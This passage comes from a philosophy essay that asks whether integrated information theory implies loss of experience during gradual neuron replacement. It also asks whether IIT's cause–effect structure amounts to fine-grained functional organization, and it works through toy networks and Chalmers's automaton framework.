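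Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a firmer basis for his assumptions about introspection, but he suspects that the argument could be repaired, since something bizarre is clearly happening to Joe. One possible repair is for Chalmers to drop the notion of pathology and claim only that in every known case of massive error about one's own experience, something has also gone wrong with how the person functions. This claim is empirical and doesn't depend on a definition of pathology. But the evidence for it comes only from brains made entirely of neurons, and the dispute is about whether the pattern holds in other systems.

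van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, find a different gap. They call the man with the switch in his head Bob. CarboBob is the system that includes Bob's original visual cortex, and SiliBob is the system that includes the silicon one. When someone flips the switch, CarboBob's experience of red gives way to SiliBob's experience of blue. It doesn't follow that either system experiences a *change* from red to blue. Chalmers assumes that one person is watching the colours alternate, and van Heuveln and colleagues argue that this begs the question. They think it would be equally question-begging to insist on two people, because one can reasonably identify an individual either by its material or by its functional organization.

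They agree with Chalmers that it would be very implausible for Bob to experience the colours dancing and report nothing, but they deny that anyone in the story experiences this. They argue that a system has to recollect its earlier experience in order to experience a change, and they conclude that neither system would notice a difference.

Chalmers can answer that the switch affects only a small region, and we don't normally think a person has been replaced when a small part of their brain changes. If Bob survives the switch, he is a rational man who saw red a moment ago, now sees blue, and believes the apple looks the same. Even if he never experiences the transition, his belief about the last few seconds is false.

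IIT's defenders can use both objections. They can say that introspection is wrong whenever the underlying causal structure doesn't support the reported experience, and they can treat CarboBob and SiliBob as two different physical substrates. But the argument about Bob doesn't apply to Joe, because Joe is wrong about his present experience and his error doesn't depend on memory.

### Accepting that experience fades

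Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that experience would fade during the surgery. They are idealists, who think that consciousness is fundamental and that matter is how it appears from outside. In their view, a subject must also be alive, meaning that it continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. A chip can copy a neuron's signals but isn't part of this living process, so each replacement removes a little of the subject. They suggest that the patient's thoughts might feel increasingly mechanical or foreign until only a speaking automaton remained.

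Some who reject the argument find some support in artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98 percent of amputees experience a phantom limb, and new users of a prosthesis find it unnatural. But an artificial leg doesn't send the nervous system the signals that the original leg sent, so it is poor evidence about a chip that sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces. Chalmers would expect experience to change with the leg but not with the chip.

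Bekkers and Ciaunica's patient also resembles Searle's, and Chalmers can again ask how someone could come to find their own thoughts foreign when their functional organization is the same as before. Bekkers and Ciaunica seem to want this feeling of foreignness to be detectable, because they say that a fully replaced subject who behaved and reported as before would count as evidence against their view. Yet they also say that the machine would keep behaving perfectly throughout. If its behaviour includes its reports, then the surgery they describe would produce the very evidence they say would count against them.

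Some people expect experience to fade as neurons are replaced because they think only living things can be conscious. Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) can't give that reason, because IIT doesn't require a conscious system to be alive. Under IIT, a silicon part with the right connections could help to sustain a headache, so defenders of the theory have to work out from the wiring which replacements would take away any of the patient's experience.

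## What the theory predicts at each step of the replacement

IIT's proponents have analysed machines, but not a brain that is partly neurons and partly something else. Most of the predictions in this section therefore come from applying their published definitions to such a brain, and the proponents might dispute some of these inferences.

IIT's prediction depends mainly on what the surgeon installs. She could use artificial neurons wired together like the originals, put a separate digital chip in each neuron's place, or follow Shanahan and move the neurons' work to a computer outside the head. The patient says the same things in all three cases, but under IIT the headache can survive the first procedure and must end at some point during the third.

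### Artificial neurons with the original wiring

Neuromorphic hardware has physical parts that connect and interact as neurons do. Suppose each artificial neuron either fires or stays silent, like the original, and responds to its neighbours with the same probabilities. IIT's calculation starts from the transition probability matrix, and in Albantakis and colleagues' account, the material of the units has no further role. If the matrix stays the same, the borders of the complex and its cause–effect structure do too.

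Under IIT, two systems with exactly the same cause–effect structure have the same experience, even on different substrates. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, states this as a general rule, and *What we are is more than what we do* accepts it for a finished silicon brain. So if each replacement preserves that structure, the patient's headache continues at every step, and the patient is right to complain about it. Chalmers would agree, so this version of the surgery is no objection to IIT.

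A recent change to the theory adds a complication. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, argue that a system can make a difference to itself only if more than one outcome is open to it. Their new definition of φs therefore includes a ceiling:

φs ≤ −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the system produces the next state it specifies. If that state is certain, p is 1 and φs is zero. For a single unit that tends to stay in its current state, φs is highest when the unit is only moderately reliable.

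Engineers usually want silicon parts to be as reliable as possible, which could be a problem, but the ceiling falls to zero only if a system has no alternatives at its own grain. Mayner and colleagues point out that a large unit such as a neuron can have alternatives even when its smallest parts are nearly deterministic, because many arrangements of those parts count as the same state of the neuron. Under the revision, a silicon brain could still be conscious, but its artificial neurons would have to match the variability of real ones as well as their typical responses.

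The new ceiling also affects an example that IIT's proponents rely on, the four-unit network that Findlay and colleagues simulated on a computer. The network is deterministic, so if its units were the smallest there are, it would now have a φs of zero, just like the computer simulating it. Keeping the contrast between the two would require adding some noise or treating the four units as larger things with parts of their own.

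### A separate chip for each neuron

In Chalmers's original thought experiment, a separate chip replaces each neuron. This preserves the connections between neurons, but a chip's internal structure may be nothing like a neuron's. IIT's prediction therefore depends on whether the chip counts as one unit.

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for deciding this. It uses the term *micro units* for the smallest things an experimenter could observe and manipulate. To define a larger unit, one chooses a group of micro units, the number of their updates that make up one update of the larger unit, and a rule that sorts everything the group does in that time into exactly two states. For a chip, the rule might be that it is "on" if it sends a pulse within a hundredth of a second and "off" otherwise.

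The group qualifies as a unit only if its φs is higher than that of any smaller group inside it. Unlike a complex, it doesn't also need a higher φs than the larger sets that contain it. If a system can be divided into units in several acceptable ways, the correct division is the one that gives the whole complex the highest φs.

If a chip qualifies and responds to its neighbours as the neuron did, it can take the neuron's place in the calculation, and the patient loses nothing. Many chips would not qualify, including any in which signals run only from input to output. A tiny stored-program computer probably would not qualify either, since the one that Findlay and colleagues analysed does not.

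A chip that fails this test doesn't necessarily drop out of the complex. The circuits between its input and output still lie on loops that run through the rest of the brain, and Marshall and colleagues allow one complex to contain units of different sizes. The patient's complex might therefore include both neurons and individual logic gates. Its cause–effect structure would differ from the original, so the experience would differ too, but it might still be rich. Alternatively, the set with the highest φs might exclude the gates, and the complex would lose a member. Deciding between these possibilities would require calculating φs for a realistic chip and brain, which is far beyond current methods.

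The neurons replaced at each step may not be the units that matter to the theory. *Intrinsic units* leaves open whether the brain's units are synapses, neurons or small columns of neurons. If they are synapses, a chip that copies only a neuron's outgoing signals replaces many units at once with something different. If they are columns, the first few chips change only the inside of a unit. The patient might then notice nothing because the experience has not changed, until one more chip stops the column from qualifying as a unit.

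### One computer for all the neurons

Shanahan's procedure also removes the physical connections between the neurons it replaces. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes even a small computer of this kind as only an aggregate of "dust". If the same is true of the computer in Shanahan's procedure, no part of it can take a neuron's place, and each transfer removes a member from the complex.

It also removes every route that ran through that member. To calculate the φs of a set of units, we hold everything outside the set fixed in its current state, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as making it "causally inert". Suppose neuron B used to carry signals from neuron A to neuron C, and the computer now does B's job. If A fires, the computer still makes C fire a moment later. But when we calculate φs for a set that includes A and C, we hold the computer fixed, so nothing A does makes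 any difference to C. A still influences C in reality, but IIT no longer counts that influence as part of the set's power over itself.

The rule that influences passing through outsiders don't count as internal makes more sense when two people are talking. One person's words affect the other's brain, and the reply affects the first person's brain. Tononi and Koch say that the pair has some integrated information, but much less than either brain, so there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the pair. If influences that pass through the other person counted as internal, it would be hard to say where one person's mind stopped.

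IIT's proponents treat some loops in an ordinary brain the same way. These loops carry signals from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back. Albantakis and colleagues think they are critical for many cognitive functions but don't appear to contribute directly to experience. After the transfer, the computer relates to the remaining neurons in much the same way. It can affect what the patient experiences, as the eyes do, without being part of the system that has the experience.

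Holding the outside fixed is straightforward for a single update of the smallest units, but a neuron is much larger, and one of its updates may contain many smaller ones. *Intrinsic units* allows outside units to carry influence between members of a complex during the longer update, provided that each outside unit serves only one member, since otherwise its power would count more than once. A small relay that worked for a single neuron might therefore preserve a route for influence. A processor that handles all the neurons' signals in turn could serve only one member, so most of the routes through it would be lost. This suggests that the patient might lose nothing when the first neuron moves to the computer, and that the losses begin once many simulated neurons share the same circuits.

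### A ring of six units

A small example shows what can happen when units leave a complex. IIT's authors don't discuss this network, but one can check it by hand using a condition they state. Six units form a ring, with one extra connection:

1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 1, and 6 → 4

A set of units can have a φs above zero only if every unit in it can reach every other by following arrows within the set. Otherwise φs is zero, for the same reason as in a one-way circuit. The six units together meet this condition, and so do units 4, 5 and 6 alone, because of the short loop 4 → 5 → 6 → 4.

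Now the computer takes over unit 3. It receives the signals from unit 2 and sends unit 4 whatever unit 3 would have sent. The other five units behave as they would have, and so does anything the ring controls. But unit 2 no longer sends signals to any unit in the set, so units 1 and 2 can't reach the others. The largest set that meets the condition shrinks from six units to three.

If the computer takes over unit 5 instead, this breaks both loops and no set is left. A single unit doesn't qualify either, because none of the units acts on itself.

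| Unit moved to the computer | Loops that remain | Largest set that could be a complex |
|---|---|---|
| None | The ring and the short loop | 6 units |
| 1, 2 or 3 | The short loop | 3 units |
| 4, 5 or 6 | None | No set |

The order of replacement also matters, even though it doesn't affect the outputs. If the surgeon replaces the units in order from 1 to 6, the largest possible complex has three units after each of the first three steps, and no complex is possible after the fourth. If she starts with unit 5, no complex is possible after the first step.

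The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the table gives only upper limits. For instance, units 4, 5 and 6 might have had a higher φs than the whole ring from the beginning. In that case the complex never included unit 3, and moving that unit out removes nothing from the complex. Under the 2026 revision, the units must also be slightly unreliable for any set to have a φs above zero.

The example also considers only one update at a time and assumes that the computer can't join the complex. If some circuit in the computer qualified as a unit and took over unit 3's connections, the ring would be complete again. This is most plausible when the computer simulates only one unit, since it then does the same job as a separate chip.

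### Why the loss need not be smooth

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan expects Φ to fall gradually as the share of simulated neurons grows, but that share is a poor predictor of Φ. According to IIT, a surgeon who started with the cerebellum could replace 80 percent of the patient's neurons with simulated ones without removing any from the complex that has the headache.

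Once she reaches that complex, replacing a single unit can greatly reduce Φ. Albantakis and colleagues analyse a network of five units whose Φ is 10.79 when a unit called E is on, and somewhat higher when E is off. If E is permanently stuck off, the complex shrinks to the other four units and Φ drops to 3.31. Suppose the computer took over E while E was off. If we held the computer fixed, the calculation for the other four units would be the same as if E were stuck. Replacing one of the five units would therefore remove about two-thirds of Φ, even though the network would behave exactly as before.

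A plain ring, without the extra connection, is even more fragile, because moving any one of its units to the computer would leave no loop. Albantakis and colleagues note that making such a ring longer doesn't change its φs, so by the same reasoning a single transfer could destroy a ring-shaped complex of a million units.

Unlike a ring, the cortex is densely connected, so signals can get from one unit to another by many routes, and losing a few units will usually leave the rest connected. These small networks show that IIT doesn't guarantee a gradual decline, but they give no reason to think that the patient's experience would end when the first neuron is replaced.

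Dense connections don't guarantee one either, because a complex can shrink while all its units can still reach one another. Albantakis and colleagues show this with a slightly modified version of their six-unit lattice. The six units together still had a positive φs, but four of them had a slightly higher φs (0.15), so those four became the complex. A complex of n units can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, so shrinking from six units to four lowers the maximum from 63 to 15. The number of possible relations falls much further.

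The patient's experience could also split. Suppose a network has two loops, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 and 4 → 5 → 6 → 4, with unit 7 carrying signals from 3 to 4 and unit 8 carrying signals from 6 to 1. All eight units can reach one another, so they could form one complex. If the computer takes over unit 7, the first loop can no longer reach the second, and the largest sets of units that can all reach one another are the two loops. *System Integrated Information* describes how fault lines, or weak points in a network's connections, can lead to separate complexes like these.

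Tononi and Koch predict such a split if the fibres between the two halves of the brain gradually stop working. In their case the halves also stop exchanging signals, but in the replacement patient the computer would keep passing signals between them. There could then be two subjects in one head who together still behaved like one person, and neither would say anything to suggest that the other was there.

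Under IIT, each kind of experience corresponds to part of the cause–effect structure, so which experiences disappear first depends on where the surgeon starts. Visual experience may go first if she begins with the neurons that support vision, or the headache if she begins with those that support pain. Two patients with the same number of neurons replaced could therefore describe the same basketball game in the same words while missing entirely different parts of the experience.

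The loss also would not have to resemble the one Chalmers describes, in which Joe's bright red fades to a tepid pink. When a unit leaves the complex, the distinctions and relations that depended on it, which Albantakis and colleagues call a "Φ-fold", disappear or change. Losing a Φ-fold might make a colour paler or leave the patient unable to experience one shade as different from another. IIT's proponents have begun to work out which structures correspond to the experience of space, but they would need a similar account of colour to predict what Joe sees.

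### Chalmers's objection to discontinuity

Chalmers doubts that experience would vanish suddenly, because any cut-off would be arbitrary and would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature.

IIT has a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. As *Intrinsic units* explains, a complex has exactly the borders it has because every overlapping set has a lower φs. If the patient's experience changed abruptly after a certain neuron was replaced, that would be because an overlapping set now had a higher φs than the old complex. Someone with complete knowledge of the wiring could work out in advance which neuron it would be.

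The demand for continuity is harder to meet. Chalmers would suggest replacing the crucial neuron in smaller pieces. In the ring, unit 3 and the computer could jointly drive unit 4 while the surgeon gradually reduced unit 3's contribution. Suppose that the φs of the whole ring starts above that of units 4, 5 and 6 and falls smoothly toward zero as she does so. At some point it drops below theirs, and the complex changes from six units to three, even though her last adjustment was tiny. A smooth change in φs can thus abruptly change which set of units has the highest value.

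Chalmers could reply that no known fundamental law picks a single winner the way an election does. In IIT, the rule that only the set with the highest φs is conscious is a basic postulate, and nothing more gradual underlies it. A defender can answer that every experience has definite borders, so any law of consciousness has to select one set from many overlapping candidates. This answer depends on the exclusion axiom, which not everyone finds obvious.

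Even if defenders of IIT can justify sudden jumps, they still have to deal with patients like Joe. They could avoid such cases only if experience dropped from nearly full to almost none in a single step. This seems unlikely in a densely connected cortex, where some of the remaining neurons would usually still form a sizeable complex. The patient would probably still be conscious after the first jump, but would describe their experience of the game exactly as before and be wrong about much of it. Chalmers presents sudden loss and cases like Joe's as alternatives, but IIT may well imply both.

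### Circuits that do nothing

In the dancing qualia argument, Chalmers ignores the silicon backup while it is idle because it has no effect on the rest of the brain. Under IIT, the idle backup is also not part of the patient's complex, because a member has to affect the others as well as be affected by them. But the theory implies that the backup could have its own experience while idle if its parts were suitably connected.

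This matters most after someone flips the switch, because the idle circuit is then the patient's own visual cortex. The cortex is still alive, still receives signals from the rest of the brain, and still has its internal feedback connections. IIT's proponents think that the back of the cortex, which includes the visual areas, is a likely location of consciousness. If the silicon circuit is a conventional computer that can't join the patient's complex, the patient would lose the experience of the apple, but the disconnected cortex might form a separate complex and go on seeing red, unable to affect what the patient says.

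Under IIT, a neuron that is silent but able to fire still contributes to experience, unlike one that can't fire. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that this goes against a common intuition that elements doing nothing don't matter.

The distinction complicates Shanahan's torture case, in which Tononi's biological neurons lie dormant in his head during the torture. If they are only silent, and could still respond to one another, they form a working brain at rest. Albantakis and colleagues say an inactive system of this kind can support an experience, such as one of empty space or "pure presence". Tononi's brain might therefore be having a peaceful experience while the simulation makes his body scream. If the nanobots have disabled the neurons, his brain has no such experience.

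Chalmers would say the dormant neurons are irrelevant to the person screaming, since they play no part in producing anything that person does. A defender of IIT can't say what anyone in the story experiences without knowing how the nanobots switched the neurons off.

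## Whether cause-effect structure is just fine-grained functional organization

Chalmers and the proponents of IIT describe a brain in much the same terms. They divide it into parts, list the states each part can be in, and say how each part's next state depends on the others. They leave out what the parts are made of. Yet Chalmers concludes that a computer simulating a brain would share its experiences, while Tononi and Koch conclude that it would have almost none.

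The similarity raises the question of whether IIT is a kind of functionalism. In 2015, Shanahan's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* called IIT "a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism". Eleven years later, *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which he wrote with thirteen others, called it an "intrinsic causal-structure functionalism", though the report says that not every author shares every view in it. If the later label is right, defenders of IIT agree with Chalmers that organization determines experience, and their disagreement with him about the patient must be over what counts as organization.

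### What it takes to implement a computation

Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program if we can choose which of its physical states stand for which program states. Chalmers replies in "A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition", which he wrote in 1993 and published in 2011.

The simplest kind of program he considers is a *finite-state automaton*. It is in one state at a time, and its rules give the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. A physical system implements the automaton if we can match its physical states to the formal ones so that, whenever a rule leads from one formal state to another, being in a physical state matched to the first reliably causes the system to enter one matched to the second. The rules cover situations that may never arise, so a recording of one run doesn't implement the automaton.

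Such an automaton has only a single overall state, with no parts. To describe something like a brain, Chalmers uses a *combinatorial-state automaton* (CSA), whose state is a list of substates, [S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ]. Each substate has its own rule, which determines its next value from the current list and the inputs. A system that implements a CSA needs a separate physical part for each substate, and Chalmers suggests requiring that each part occupy its own region of space. The parts must also affect one another according to the rules. Chalmers calls this pattern of interaction the system's *causal topology*, and elsewhere its functional organization, so his principle implies that anything implementing the right CSA has the brain's experiences.

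The difference between the two kinds of automaton matters for the three three-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues use to separate function from experience. Each network gives an output after every eighth input pulse, and all step through eight overall states in the same order. The first two each form a single complex with a φs of 2, but the second has far fewer distinctions and relations and a Φ of only 3.64. The third has a φs of zero and splits into two smaller complexes.

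The three networks implement the same finite-state automaton, but their units depend on one another in different ways, so they implement different CSAs. Chalmers can agree with IIT's proponents that the networks might differ in experience.

### One network, built and simulated

A harder case is a network that someone builds physically and then simulates on a processor. Suppose it has three units, each on or off:

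- A turns on if B or C is on.
- B turns on if A and C are both on.
- C turns on if exactly one of A and B is on.

If only B is on at first, A and C are on at the next step, then all three, then A and B, then A alone. The rules also cover the other states, so the complete table has eight rows.

In the physical version, three logic gates send signals to each other along wires. In the simulation, a processor stores the gates' states in three memory cells, a, b and c. It reads b and c, works out the new value for a, and puts it in a spare cell, because the other two calculations use the old value of a. It works out new values for b and c in the same way, then copies all three into place. This whole sequence corresponds to one step of the network.

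If we treat each memory cell as a part and each pass as a step, the simulation has the same table as the gates. We can check this by intervening between passes. If all three cells are off and someone switches b on, the next pass turns a and c on and b off, as would happen in the gates. The processor therefore implements the same CSA. Chalmers's definition does not require the influence of b on a to travel along its own wire. In *The Conscious Mind*, he argues similarly that when a computer simulates a brain, the voltages in its circuits really do cause one another to change in the same pattern as the neurons.

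IIT's analysis of the gates begins with the same table, but its analysis of the simulation begins with the smallest units that someone could manipulate, which we can take to be the computer's own gates, and considers every way of grouping them. One such group is the three memory cells. Over a single tick of the clock, with the processor held fixed, each cell either keeps its value or takes whatever the processor is currently writing. No cell affects another, so together they have a φs of zero. Over a whole pass the cells do affect one another, but only through circuits that they all share, and IIT doesn't count such influence as the cells' own.

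| | Three gates | Simulation on a processor |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, for Chalmers | A, B and C | Memory cells a, b and c |
| One step, for Chalmers | One update of the gates | One pass through the program |
| Dependencies among these parts | The eight-row table | The same eight-row table |
| Where IIT starts | The three gates | All the gates in the computer |
| How the parts affect one another | Separate wires | Shared circuits |

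The computer running the simulation has two causal patterns. Its memory cells depend on one another as the network's units do, while its gates depend on one another in a different and more complicated way. Someone might object that the simulation only represents the network's pattern. *Algorithmic Causality* (2019), a blog post, argues that it is contradictory to treat a numerical computation as equivalent to a brain when its physical causality is entirely different. But both patterns are physical facts about the machine, so the presence of the gates' pattern doesn't show that the network's pattern is missing. Chalmers and IIT's proponents disagree about which pattern matters for experience.

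### Chalmers's question about von Neumann machines

In July 2024 Chalmers publicly asked why, according to IIT, a von Neumann machine could not be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* sets out his reasoning. IIT specifies a system's causal structure as a *probabilistic automaton*, meaning a set of parts with rules that give the probability of each next state. A von Neumann machine can implement automata that have a Φ above zero. Under IIT, we also examine every level of description and keep the one with the highest Φ. So it seems we should find the simulated automaton at one of those levels and assign its Φ to the machine.

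The paper's answer is that Φ is low at every level, because the processor and other underlying components mediate the causal relations in the virtual system.

Mediation alone can't be the reason. One neuron affects another through chemicals that cross the gap between them, and hardly any cause in a brain acts directly. If intermediaries removed causal power, brains would have none either. The difference must be that the processor carries every unit's signals, whereas a synapse serves one connection. *Intrinsic units* draws this distinction with its rule that an outside component may serve only one member of a complex, which is meant to avoid counting the same causal power more than once.

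This is a better answer to Chalmers, because it explains why a description in terms of memory cells doesn't qualify even though the cells follow the right table. He could still ask why sharing matters. If the processor reliably makes a respond to b and also makes b respond to c, both dependencies exist. Double counting seems to be a problem only when adding up causal power, which Chalmers isn't doing.

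Findlay and colleagues published the detailed calculation, an analysis of a computer simulating four units, five months after Chalmers asked his question. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the four units have a Φ of 391.25, far higher than that of any part of the computer. The calculation confirms that the theory's rules lead to the result its proponents expected, but Chalmers's question is partly about whether those rules are right.

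### Whether IIT's differences are differences in organization

Defenders of IIT say that they find causes by intervening on a system, not by relying on a description of what it computes. Interventions matter for Chalmers too, because his rules specify what would happen in every state, including those the system never enters by itself. The natural way to test such a rule is to put the system in the relevant state and watch. The two sides differ over what can count as a part and what to hold fixed during an intervention.

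IIT also counts units that are silent but could have fired. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* contrasts this with a common objection to computational theories. The objection is that consciousness should depend on what a brain actually does, whereas whether something is a computation depends on what it would have done in other circumstances. The paper cites the philosopher Colin Klein's argument that an anaesthetic presumably works by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. If the objection succeeds, it threatens Chalmers's view and IIT equally, since both count how an inactive unit would respond.

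Some functionalists are stricter about which components count. The philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a machine called Olympia that mechanically goes through one particular run of a program. Extra machinery stands by in case anything happens differently, but on this run it stays idle. It seems odd that attaching it could make Olympia conscious. Kanai and Ma respond that a component belongs to the relevant organization only if it helps to produce the system's current state, which rules out the idle machinery. Their condition is less clear for a silent neuron. Its silence may help to determine what its neighbours do next, so they could reasonably count it as active in the required sense.

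The exclusion postulate is a more important difference. On Chalmers's account, one machine can implement many CSAs at once. The computer simulating our three-unit network implements both the network's CSA and the CSA of its own gates. Under IIT, when candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φs is conscious.

The competition depends only on causal organization, but it makes a system's experience depend on its surroundings. In the example Albantakis and colleagues use to introduce their method, the pair A and B is the complex because its φs is higher than that of the trio A, B and C. If we changed how C responds to A and B so that the trio's φs rose above the pair's, A and B could affect each other exactly as before but would no longer have an experience of their own. For Chalmers, a pattern that is sufficient for an experience remains sufficient whatever is attached to it,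 so exclusion further restricts which causal organization is sufficient for experience.

Without assuming exclusion, Kanai and Ma allow that a system could be conscious at more than one grain, so a simulation might have experience at the level of its simulated neurons whatever happens among its transistors. They say that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether the exclusion axiom is true. But dropping exclusion wouldn't be enough to reconcile IIT with their view. If the three memory cells don't form a valid set of units, or have a φs of zero, they have no experience even without competitors. IIT would also need different rules about units and shared circuits.

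### Why the choice of units matters

Kanai and Ma also point out that IIT's analysis of a computer takes the hardware elements as its units, which they call an external choice. A unit could instead be a combination of elements, such as a weighted mixture of several hardware variables, and this might capture the system's own organization better.

The two counters that cycle through four states show how much depends on this choice. In the first, B flips at every step, and A flips whenever B is on. Now describe the same circuit with two new variables. X is on when A is on, and Y is on when A and B differ. At each step

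X′ = Y and Y′ = not X

where the prime marks the next value. These are the rules of the other counter, with X in place of A and Y in place of B. If X and Y could be units, a one-way circuit with a φs of zero would become a loop with a φs above zero, though nobody has touched a wire.

Neither Chalmers nor IIT allows this. Y has no region of its own, since its value depends on both A and B, and IIT builds larger units out of separate groups of smaller ones. Kanai and Ma leave open which choice of units is right, but without some limit on mixtures, they couldn't use the circuit's wiring to distinguish the two counters. IIT's requirement that units be physical is therefore less arbitrary than they suggest, because it excludes mixtures, as Chalmers's requirement of separate regions does. But the memory cells in our simulation do occupy separate regions, so this reason for being strict about units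 doesn't rule them out.

### Where recent frameworks put IIT

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* classifies fourteen objections to conscious digital machines by their force and by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical structure. The weakest objections only challenge computational functionalism, stronger ones make digital consciousness unlikely, and the strongest rule it out. The paper puts IIT among the strongest objections about physical structure.

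That classification fits stored-program computers but is too strong for digital systems in general. The network with a Φ of 391.25 in Findlay and colleagues' study consists of units that are either on or off. Under the version of IIT they used, a copy built from digital logic gates with the same connections would be conscious. The paper's introduction describes a position that fits IIT better. It holds that computational functionalism is false but that a digital machine could still be conscious if its hardware has the right architecture.

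*From cacophony to hierarchy* uses five levels of description: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, and the organism together with its environment. It places IIT at the level of intrinsic causal structure. Systems that match in causal structure also match in computation, but systems that match in computation can differ in causal structure, because one computation can run on very different hardware. The paper gives both a computational and a causal reading of recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback in the brain. Feedback in the algorithm may be enough, or the brain's parts may need to act physically on one another.

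The report also argues that Findlay and colleagues' computer is not computationally equivalent to its target, because the two produce the same outputs with different algorithms. Findlay and colleagues, however, speak of "full functional equivalence". The disagreement arises because "equivalence" can mean that two systems share their outputs, their sequence of overall states, or the dependencies among their parts. Those dependencies vary with how finely we divide the systems. The computer looks up its next state in a table and the target doesn't, so their procedures differ at a fine grain. But the computer's data registers depend on one another as the target's units do, and for Chalmers that is enough for equivalence if this grain determines the system's behaviour.

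Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, treat Chalmers's view and IIT as related. They hold that if consciousness is computational, it must depend on a structure that the system has regardless of how anyone labels its states. They set two conditions. Renaming the system's variables must not change the structure, and the variables must constrain one another in ways that interventions would reveal. A bimetallic strip bends reliably when heated, but it fails the second condition because, described simply, it has only one variable.

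Ma and Kanai also separate three choices in describing a computation. The first is a label, such as reading a voltage as a 1 or as a musical note, and it makes no difference to the system. The second is where the system ends and which variables to measure. A scientist can be wrong about this, because interventions may fail to produce the predicted effects. The third is the grain, which the system's own dynamics can determine once the other two are fixed. Ma and Kanai treat IIT's exclusion postulate as one of several rules for finding that grain. Another is to choose the grain at which interventions give the most information about the next state. They see their view as a further constraint on organizational invariance, because Chalmers doesn't say how the system itself determines which organization is relevant.

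An earlier version of Kanai and Ma's view, *canonical functionalism*, treats two internal states as the same if they would lead to the same outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. This removes any need for an interpreter, but it also makes a brain equivalent to a look-up table with the same complete behaviour. Some constraint on internal structure is therefore necessary, so they added interventions on and measurements of internal parts.

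They illustrate the change with a network of two units, x and y, and an input. At each step x copies y, and y turns on if exactly one of x and the input is on. They compare three ways of building it:

- Two registers that a machine updates repeatedly realize the network's internal organization.
- A feed-forward chain with new components for every step does not, because no single component plays the part of y throughout. Holding y on for ten steps would take ten separate interventions.
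- A table of outputs does not, because nothing in it need correspond to y at all.

The registers can be memory cells controlled by a clock, so our simulated three-unit network seems to qualify too. Kanai and Ma say only that stored-program computers in general may or may not qualify. Their view therefore agrees with IIT about feed-forward copies but allows for Chalmers's conclusion about simulations.

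*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects that this kind of functionalism only moves the abstraction from labels to causal structure. Two systems can share a causal profile and still differ in physical constitution. Anyone who thinks constitution matters in itself can make the same objection to IIT.

### What follows for the replacement argument

Chalmers and IIT's proponents both hold that two systems with the same organization at a certain grain have the same experience. For Chalmers, any grain that determines behaviour is enough. For IIT, the systems must match down to their smallest units, along with any surroundings that might compete with them. Systems that match this closely also match at coarser grains, so Chalmers's principle implies that they have the same experience. But systems can match at the grain of neurons and differ below it, so a match that satisfies Chalmers's principle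 may not satisfy IIT's.

In this broad sense, IIT is a form of functionalism, though its proponents could object that it concerns what physically exists rather than abstract roles. They accept that replacing every part with another material leaves experience unchanged as long as the cause–effect structure stays the same, and that seems to be all a functionalist about fine-grained causal roles has to claim.

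Classifying cause-effect structure as fine-grained functional organization weakens the comparison between consciousness and mass. A simulated star doesn't bend space-time like a real one, but neither does a lightweight model whose parts interact in the same pattern. Under IIT, consciousness is preserved when the material changes but the pattern doesn't, so in this respect it resembles computation more than mass. Defenders of IIT can still deny that a simulation has the right pattern at the right grain, but the comparison with a star doesn't show which grain is right.

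Classifying IIT as a functionalism also doesn't protect it from the replacement argument. Suppose the surgeon moves the patient's neurons to an external computer, as Shanahan describes. A defender can correctly say that the patient's functional organization has changed, since signals that once had their own routes now pass through a processor one at a time. But this change is at a finer grain than the one that determines everything the patient says and does. Chalmers's argument is meant to show that such fine differences don't matter to experience, and calling them functional doesn't answer it. If we decided instead that IIT is not a functionalism, it would still imply that the patient loses experience while their reports stay the same.

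Chalmers can't settle the question by definition either. His principle specifies functional organization at the level of individual neurons because that level is probably fine enough to determine behaviour, but someone who thinks experience depends on smaller differences will want a reason to stop there. The fading and dancing qualia arguments are his reason, so he can't treat the principle as an independent premise in them.

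*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* says that the outcome of the dispute between IIT and computational functionalism will depend on which better explains human consciousness. That is a sensible test of whether integration matters at all, but it is less able to settle at which grain integration matters. In an ordinary brain, the pattern among neurons occurs together with the physical connections that carry it, so an anaesthetic that disrupts one also disrupts the other.

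A defender who found the replacement argument convincing could keep much of IIT but apply it at a different grain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* mentions a computational functionalist version of the theory, which measures integration in the computation rather than the hardware. If we applied Φ to the CSA that a computer implements, a faithful simulation would have the same value as the brain, and the patient would still have the headache after the move to the computer. IIT's defenders would then have to give up the claim that a computer's software makes no difference to whether it is conscious.

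## Whether a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience

Defenders of unmodified IIT have to accept that someone like Joe is possible. Half of Joe's neurons have been replaced, and he reports bright red while experiencing a tepid pink. Chalmers finds such a large error hard to believe, but neurologists have met blind people who say they can see and paralysed people who say they have just moved an arm. If people already make mistakes this large, Joe's may be less incredible than Chalmers thinks.

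How much these cases help depends on how closely they resemble Joe's. Joe is wrong about an experience he is having now, he reasons as well as anyone else, and his brain has the same functional organization as before the surgery. He also reports more than he experiences. Some real patients seem to do the same, while others experience more than they can report.

### Blind people who say they can see

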